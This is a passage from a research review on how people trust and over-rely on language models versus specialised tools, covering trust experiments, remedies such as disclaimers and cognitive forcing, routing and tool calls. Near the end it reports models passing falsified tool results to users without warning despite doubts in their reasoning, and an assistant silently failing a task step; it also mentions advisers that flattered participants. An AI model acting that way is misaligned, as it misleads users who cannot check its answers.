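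| Written by | Labelled as | Trust in the survey | Trust in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Professionals | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professionals | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Professionals | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In both studies, people trusted GPT-4's text more than the professionals' text, and trusted either text more when it was labelled as written by professionals. Sun and colleagues suggest that the label may matter more than the text. In the survey, the label did make a larger difference (0.22 points) than the text (0.08). But in the laboratory the text made a larger difference (0.23) than the label (0.13), perhaps because people who read both kinds of text could compare them.

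Labels outside an experiment are usually correct, so the first and last rows are the most realistic. Correctly labelled professionals scored 0.14 points higher than correctly labelled GPT-4 in the survey and 0.11 points lower in the laboratory. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would trust professionals or GPT-4 more in practice. Similarly, in the legal-advice experiments, people preferred GPT-4o's advice only when they didn't know who had written it.

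Survey participants who favoured AI text often mentioned its clear structure and simple words, while those who favoured professionals mentioned the professionals' training and duty not to mislead. Two researchers had checked each of GPT-4's answers against the professional's and kept only those they both approved, so preferring GPT-4's text was not necessarily a mistake.

Neither study used the label of an established specialised tool, such as a hospital's risk calculator. But together they suggest that people's wariness of machines, or algorithm aversion, may reduce their trust in software made for one field, and that being specialised may do little to increase it.

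### Success on other questions

People also judge a system by what they have seen it do. A teacher who watches a student solve an advanced calculus problem can safely assume that the student can do basic calculus, because people almost always learn the basics first. The same assumption may be wrong for a language model, which might solve the advanced problem and still fail at basic ones.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate:

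change in belief = estimate after seeing the other answer − estimate before seeing it

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logical reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so they didn't simply assume that a model good at one thing was good at everything. The revisions they did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would lead to one, and did so better than larger and newer models.

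These inferences matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A can do arithmetic but no other mathematics. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose someone has 40 arithmetic questions, 30 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus, and has a mathematics program that would get them all right but takes longer to use.

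| Model | What the user infers | Questions given to the model | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It can do only arithmetic | 40 | 100 |
| B | It can do all mathematics | 100 | 70 |

Model B can answer every question that model A can, and 30 more. Its user still gets fewer right answers than model A's user, because seeing model B solve the harder problems persuades them not to use the program.

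Vafa and colleagues then used their data to estimate how well real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but worse when mistakes did serious harm. In the second case, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones. When a mistake would do serious harm, a careful user gives a model only the questions it seems almost certain to get right, so unexpected failures on those questions are especially damaging.

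This is evidence about people's expectations more than their choices, because respondents saw one answer from a hypothetical model and never decided what to ask it. Regular users of a chatbot may have learned some of its odd weaknesses. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer gaps in their abilities, though that would give people fewer chances to discover that the gaps exist.

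The mistake at Sully Island is easy to understand in these terms. Chatbots explain the causes of tides well, and giving the time of low tide seems simpler, so users may assume chatbots can do that too. A specialised tool is less likely to mislead people in this way because it accepts a narrower range of questions. A chess engine, for example, accepts only chess positions. Specialised tools can still mislead people within their own field, though. A risk calculator that works well for middle-aged patients may also return a score for a patient of 90, even if it is less accurate at that age.

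### Learning from feedback

Users can judge a system more directly by finding out whether its earlier answers were right. Jones and colleagues tested how much people learn from this in four experiments, the first three with 123, 128 and 420 students and the fourth with 263 American adults. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. An adviser then gave them advice on five of the questions, defending answers the researchers had chosen.

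The first four questions gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always defended the right answer, an unhelpful one always defended the wrong answer, and a mixed one defended the right answer twice. On the fifth question, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. Some groups received ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many participants ended up agreeing with the adviser on the fifth question.

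| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
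| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The levels differ between experiments mainly because the researchers chose the fifth question differently. In the first two, participants had been unsure of their answer, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, participants had been right and 95% confident on average, so switching was a mistake. In the fourth, they had also been confident, but they were wrong about half the time.

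When people received feedback, they followed a language model much more often if it had been helpful than if it had been unhelpful, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. In the second experiment, nearly nine in ten people followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row.

Participants did catch some of the adviser's errors. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with participants on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted wrong advice were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

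Even people who knew that an adviser was unreliable did not always act on that knowledge. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the unhelpful model only 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, but 61% had followed it on the fifth question. They weren't sure of their own answers, but there were only two options, and the model had been wrong all four times before, which was a good reason to choose the option it didn't recommend.

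Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Advisers that began by flattering the participant were more successful, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### A good record and a wrong answer

In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question. After four rounds of feedback on a helpful model, 67% of people gave up a right answer that they had felt confident about, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback made over-reliance more common when the model had a good record and less common when it had a bad one.

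These people's trust in the model was reasonable. It had been right four times out of four, including on two questions where they had been confident and wrong. They had learned that it was reliable, but they couldn't tell from this which of its answers would be wrong. Feedback of this kind can improve calibration without improving discrimination. It would help someone choose between a chatbot and a more accurate tool, but they would still need another way to catch the tool's occasional mistakes.

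### Language models and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, participants agreed with the language model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. These averages cover all five questions, including those where the adviser supported the participant's initial answer. On the first question, when the adviser's answer differed from their own, participants switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human adviser's 50% of the time.

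The arguments themselves are a likelier explanation for this than a preference for machines. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the model realised it was an AI, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest of that group. The model's messages were about four times as long as people's, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. When defending a right answer, people made false statements in 35% of conversations and the model in 5%.

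The human advisers were also ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. The experiment shows that a language model can out-argue people who may not know the answer. This is compatible with Landrum and colleagues' finding that people trust a nurse more than ChatGPT.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The high starting point is clear, but the evidence that a good record doesn't increase trust is weaker. A helpful model's success rate rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the fifth, but the increase was not significant. A rise was hard to detect in that comparison because the model was defending the right answer in about 80% of first-question cases but only half of fifth-question cases. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, the rate rose from 74% to 90%.

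### When a tool gives only an answer

The one-line hints in the third experiment are the closest thing in these studies to a tool that returns a bare answer. Overall, hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, and conversations persuaded 42%. When people received feedback, hints that had been right every time persuaded 25%, only slightly more than the 21% persuaded by a conversational model that had been wrong every time. A tool that is always right but gives no reasons could therefore persuade few more people than an unreliable chatbot does.

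With feedback, however, the odds that someone would follow a hint were about five times as high after a helpful record as after an unhelpful one. For conversations they were about eight times as high, but the two effects did not differ significantly. Jones and colleagues consider it plausible that people learn whose answers tend to be right, whatever form those answers take. On that view, users can learn to trust a tool they cannot talk to, though they trust it less at first.

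The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would ignore such a tool. The hints came from "an experimental AI assistant", not an established product, and contradicted something participants already felt sure about, whereas people usually consult a tool because they don't know the answer. Ignoring the hint on the fifth question was the right decision, since that hint was always wrong, but the same reluctance would be under-reliance if the tool were right.

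Conversation also did more than persuade people. The table shows how often advisers without feedback persuaded participants who disagreed with them on the first four questions of the third experiment.

| Form of advice | Won over when the adviser was right | Won over when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 points and of wrong ones by 16. By the break-even formula, it would make people more accurate if the adviser was right in more than about 22% of disagreements (16 ÷ 72). These figures come from an unplanned analysis of questions on which participants felt confident. When participants were unsure, right answers had no such advantage.

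Some wrong answers are also hard to defend at length. Language models told to defend a wrong answer gave it up in 8% of conversations, while those defending a right answer did so in only one of 1,467. On a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, they gave up the wrong answer 54% of the time. Users who get a bare answer they can't question miss this possible warning.

### How much feedback people would need

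The advisers in these experiments were easy to tell apart, because the helpful one was always right and the unhelpful one always wrong. Real systems differ much less. In the invented example used earlier, a specialised tool is right on 90% of questions and a language model on 80%, and their answers differ on only one question in five. Suppose a user asks both systems every question, learns the correct answer each time and keeps score.

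| Questions checked | Chance that the tool is ahead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 100 | 99% |

If a user compares a chatbot with a specialised tool on five questions, the two will often score the same, and sometimes the worse one will score higher. The user would need dozens of questions to be fairly sure which was better, and few people would check that many answers from both systems. Someone who uses only the chatbot can learn about its mistakes but never finds out whether the specialised tool would have avoided them.

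Many users get no feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may come too late to learn from, and that a failed job application or business decision can have many causes besides bad advice. Anyone who goes to the shore soon discovers whether a chatbot gave the right time for low tide, but even the eventual outcome for one patient can't show whether the ten-year heart attack estimate mentioned earlier was right.

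## What reduces misplaced deference

A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people doubt everything. They then accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. To help people choose better, a remedy has to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than it lowers acceptance of right ones. Even that may not make them more accurate if the model is usually right. For two-option questions, the break-even formula given earlier also works in reverse, so a remedy raises accuracy only if:

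model accuracy < fall for wrong answers ÷ (fall for right answers + fall for wrong answers)

A remedy that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of right answers by 10 improves users' accuracy only if the model is right less than 67% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, the same remedy lowers users' accuracy by 4 points.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

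Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, half the advice was wrong.

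One group saw ordinary advice, with an answer and reasons. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words for which GPT-4o's confidence was low. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the participant moved their answer more than halfway towards the advice.

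| Form of advice | LSAT: right advice followed | LSAT: wrong advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice but not how often they followed right advice, and the ratio between the two improved significantly (p = 0.04). But this was one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main table, it came from only two questions, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar task. Participants also couldn't do what the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had told them not to consult other sources. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer.

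Highlighting significantly reduced acceptance of wrong LSAT answers, by 18 points, but acceptance of right answers also fell by 14 points. The second drop was not significant, but if it is real, highlighting would raise accuracy only if GPT-4o was right in less than 56% of disagreements (18 ÷ (18 + 14)). The true threshold is lower, because the questions had five options and people who rejected a wrong answer often had a different wrong answer themselves. None of the remedies significantly changed accuracy. Overall, participants got 46% of the LSAT questions right after seeing the advice, and would have got 50% right by always following it.

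In the car-buying experiment, highlighting helped people with the misleading choice, perhaps because the colour marked a measurement that decided the answer. In an argument about logic, by contrast, a low-probability word may only mean that GPT-4o could have phrased the sentence in several ways. Participants who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

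Leaving the answer out of the advice worked worst in the jar task, where people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. They had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many seem to have ignored the advice instead. Those who used the advice spent longer on it.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick decisions so that people think. Doctors use versions such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely examine each explanation. They argued that people instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow its advice.

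In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first and could then revise it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

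Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. These people may have needed the help least, since they were already somewhat harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

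The low ratings are a practical obstacle. Users can switch to a chatbot that doesn't make them wait, and a developer who trains a model on users' approval has a reason to remove anything that annoys them. Showing only part of an explanation may be a less demanding version. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People could check the suggestions themselves in both tasks.

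In the usual two-stage experiment, participants also answer first, before seeing advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' study did this, including the group given ordinary advice, so the study measured what a disclaimer or highlighting adds to answering first. Answering first does little for people who have no idea of the answer, such as someone asking when low tide is.

### Adapting to the user's trust

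A warning might do less harm if only people who trust the system too much see it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on two-option science questions and on doctors' medical diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw an AI's prediction and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

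Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they then accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and counter-arguments when trust was above 8. With a simulated AI that was right 64–71% of the time, the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance among highly trusting users by 10–23%. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19–36%, so any rise in under-reliance was smaller than the fall in over-reliance. The counter-arguments therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

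A further experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group.

| User's trust | Measure | Ordinary advice | Adapted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Right decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The paper gives no figure for under-reliance among the highly trusting users, so it isn't clear whether they also rejected more right answers. The rise in accuracy can't be used to tell, because it also includes distrustful users who saw supporting arguments.

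The counter-arguments also carried more information than those in the earlier experiments. Llama answered each question ten times, and the counter-argument came from an attempt that reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-argument to show. The presence of a counter-argument was therefore a sign that the model was unsure, regardless of the argument's content.

Showing counter-arguments to everyone, regardless of how much they trusted the AI, worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users who always saw counter-arguments did worse than those who never saw them. This fits the earlier finding that two-sided explanations can make people doubt correct answers. Making highly trusting users wait 10 seconds before deciding also reduced their errors. Showing distrustful users a message saying "AI is thinking" did not help them.

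An ordinary chatbot has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of earlier questions, but their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with users' own ratings. High trust may also be justified. If a system is right 95% of the time, most of the doubts triggered by a fixed trust threshold of 8 would be misplaced.

### Disclosing limitations and evidence

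Developers could instead tell everyone in advance where a system tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on a specialised tool, an image classifier for skin cancer. They asked 418 UK adults to judge 15 of its predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

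People who received the disclosure rated individual predictions differently from those who had received the least information. But the disclosure had no significant effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions also made little difference.

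People's ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since they never learned which predictions were right. The study also measured trust rather than reliance, so it can't show whether disclosure led people to accept fewer wrong predictions.

Users can trust a language model less and still rely on it as much. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports an experiment in which 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers. When the interface displayed the evidence for each claim, they trusted the model less, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

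Disclosing a specialised tool's weaknesses could backfire when users choose between it and a chatbot, since the tool may look less reliable if the chatbot answers without qualification.

### Showing both answers

All of these experiments tested remedies on answers from a single system, so none measured whether people defer to one system over another. Participants who rejected an answer had only their own judgement to rely on, which was right just 36% of the time in Bo and colleagues' LSAT task.

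When a specialised tool is available, one remedy is to show its answer beside the language model's. In the invented example used earlier, the tool is right on 90 of 100 questions, the model is right on 80, and they disagree on 20. Fifteen of the model's 20 mistakes are among those disagreements. Showing both answers would flag three-quarters of the model's mistakes without users having to judge the model's reasons.

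Users would still have to decide which system to believe, so the display should also show how often each was right when the two disagreed. The tool was right in 15 of 20 disagreements, and showing this would make it much clearer which answer to follow. Overall accuracy is less useful because 90% for the tool and 80% for the model look similar, and a user might reasonably let a good explanation persuade them to follow the model.

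The record would have to come from questions like the user's own, and people might not give it enough weight. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy they are told about. Even Jones and colleagues' participants, who had seen an adviser's record, didn't always act on it. None of the experiments described here tested a side-by-side display, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than on evidence that it works.

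### Sending the question to the better system

Software could also choose the system for the user, which is known as routing. In the same example, the accuracy of a routing program would be:

right answers out of 100 = 75 + 20 × share of disagreements in which it picks the right system

Always using the tool gives 90 right answers, so the program has to pick correctly in more than 75% of disagreements to do better. For questions the tool was built to answer, always using it may be hard to beat. Routing is more useful for separating those questions from the rest. It could send a chess position to Stockfish and a question about the history of chess to a language model.

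*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites some encouraging evidence from a related problem. Human-AI teams benefited more consistently when the AI chose which tasks to pass to the person than when the person chose which to pass to the AI. The studies described here did not test routing between a language model and a specialised tool.

Routing also keeps users from seeing when the two systems would disagree, which a side-by-side display would show. Users see only one answer, so if the program chooses the wrong system, there may be no sign of the mistake on the screen.

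### How a language model calls a tool

A language model can also use the specialised tool and report the result in prose. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists the parts of a tool call: the tool selected, its schema (a description of the inputs it accepts), the arguments (the values the model supplies), the result, and whatever later depends on that result.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot connected to a tide service when low tide will be at Sully Island.

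1. The chatbot's developer has given the model a list of tools, with a description and schema for each. The schema for the tide service asks for a place and a date.
2. The model decides whether to call a tool, and which one. It may answer from memory instead.
3. It writes the arguments. It may enter the wrong port or the wrong day.
4. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The result may itself be wrong, or it may be in Greenwich Mean Time when the user's watch is set to summer time.
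5. The model writes its answer. It may confuse low tide with high tide, or ignore the result in favour of a time it remembers.

The final sentence can be worded just as confidently whichever of these steps went wrong, so a user who reads only the prose can't tell whether a time came from the tide service or the model made it up.

### When the tool is wrong

Current models seem more likely to repeat a tool's mistake than to override a correct result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and using it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models completed more than 98% of the tasks correctly. When the researchers altered the results of both steps, the success rate fell to 20–26%.

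Their main experiment covered 14 models and three kinds of tool. The table shows how often the models included a plausible but false result in their final answer. The last column covers only questions the models had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False results adopted | Adopted when the model had known the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model that summarised documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
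| Program for calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The researchers also tested four more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on some of the search questions. These models adopted false results about half the time. Some false results were absurd, such as a page naming "11" as the German chancellor, and the 14 models adopted such unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases. Some of the reasoning that the researchers could read included both the right answer and doubts about the false result, but the model still gave the user the false answer without a warning.

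The researchers falsified the tool results on purpose, so these rates don't show that the models trust tools too much in general. A calculator is almost always right, so a model that believes it will usually be right too. Guo and colleagues' objection to counting every accepted error as over-reliance applies to models as well as people. For tide times or chess moves, users would want the model to follow the tool. Web search is riskier because false results are more common. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when misleading results persisted, models could do worse than with no tool results at all.

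Telling the models to verify tool results made them adopt fewer false results from all three tools and largely preserved their accuracy when the results were correct. A good remedy should do both, but this one was aimed at models, and no users took part. Labels that marked a search result's reliability as low or high also helped, but less.

### Whether users notice a failed call

In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, 248 people used a language-model assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out by calling tools. The researchers chose three tasks for which its plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant as it worked, some could do both, and some could only watch.

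People who could only watch trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so being able to read every step didn't help them tell the two apart. The flawed plans were also for the riskier tasks, where people might have been expected to take more care.

The assistant failed at different points in two of the tasks. In one, the plan put two transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one. The assistant failed every time when people could not edit the plan, yet 52% of those who only watched trusted the outcome. In the other, the plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose a trip that didn't match the request. It succeeded for 6% of those who only watched and 23% of those who could correct it as it worked, so most people who could fix the mistake still missed it.

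When people could edit the plans, they fixed some mistakes and introduced others, and the work took more mental effort. On the task with the missed transaction, editing raised success from zero to between 10% and 13%. On one of the tasks with a sound plan, success was 89–95% when people left the plan alone and 75–82% when they could edit it.

A developer could make a tool call easier to check by displaying its inputs and result beside the model's answer. Someone asking about Sully Island could see whether the model had looked up the right place and day, and whether the time in its answer matched the one from the tide service. This is much less work than evaluating a plan, but it only helps users who check the displayed details.

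Yang and colleagues tested models without any users, and He and colleagues tested people with one assistant. Neither study shows whether people would follow a tool's answer more readily when a language model delivers it. Jones and colleagues' results suggest they might, since conversation persuaded far more people than a bare hint did. If so, fluent prose, which can lead people away from an accurate tool, could also make them more willing to accept its answer.
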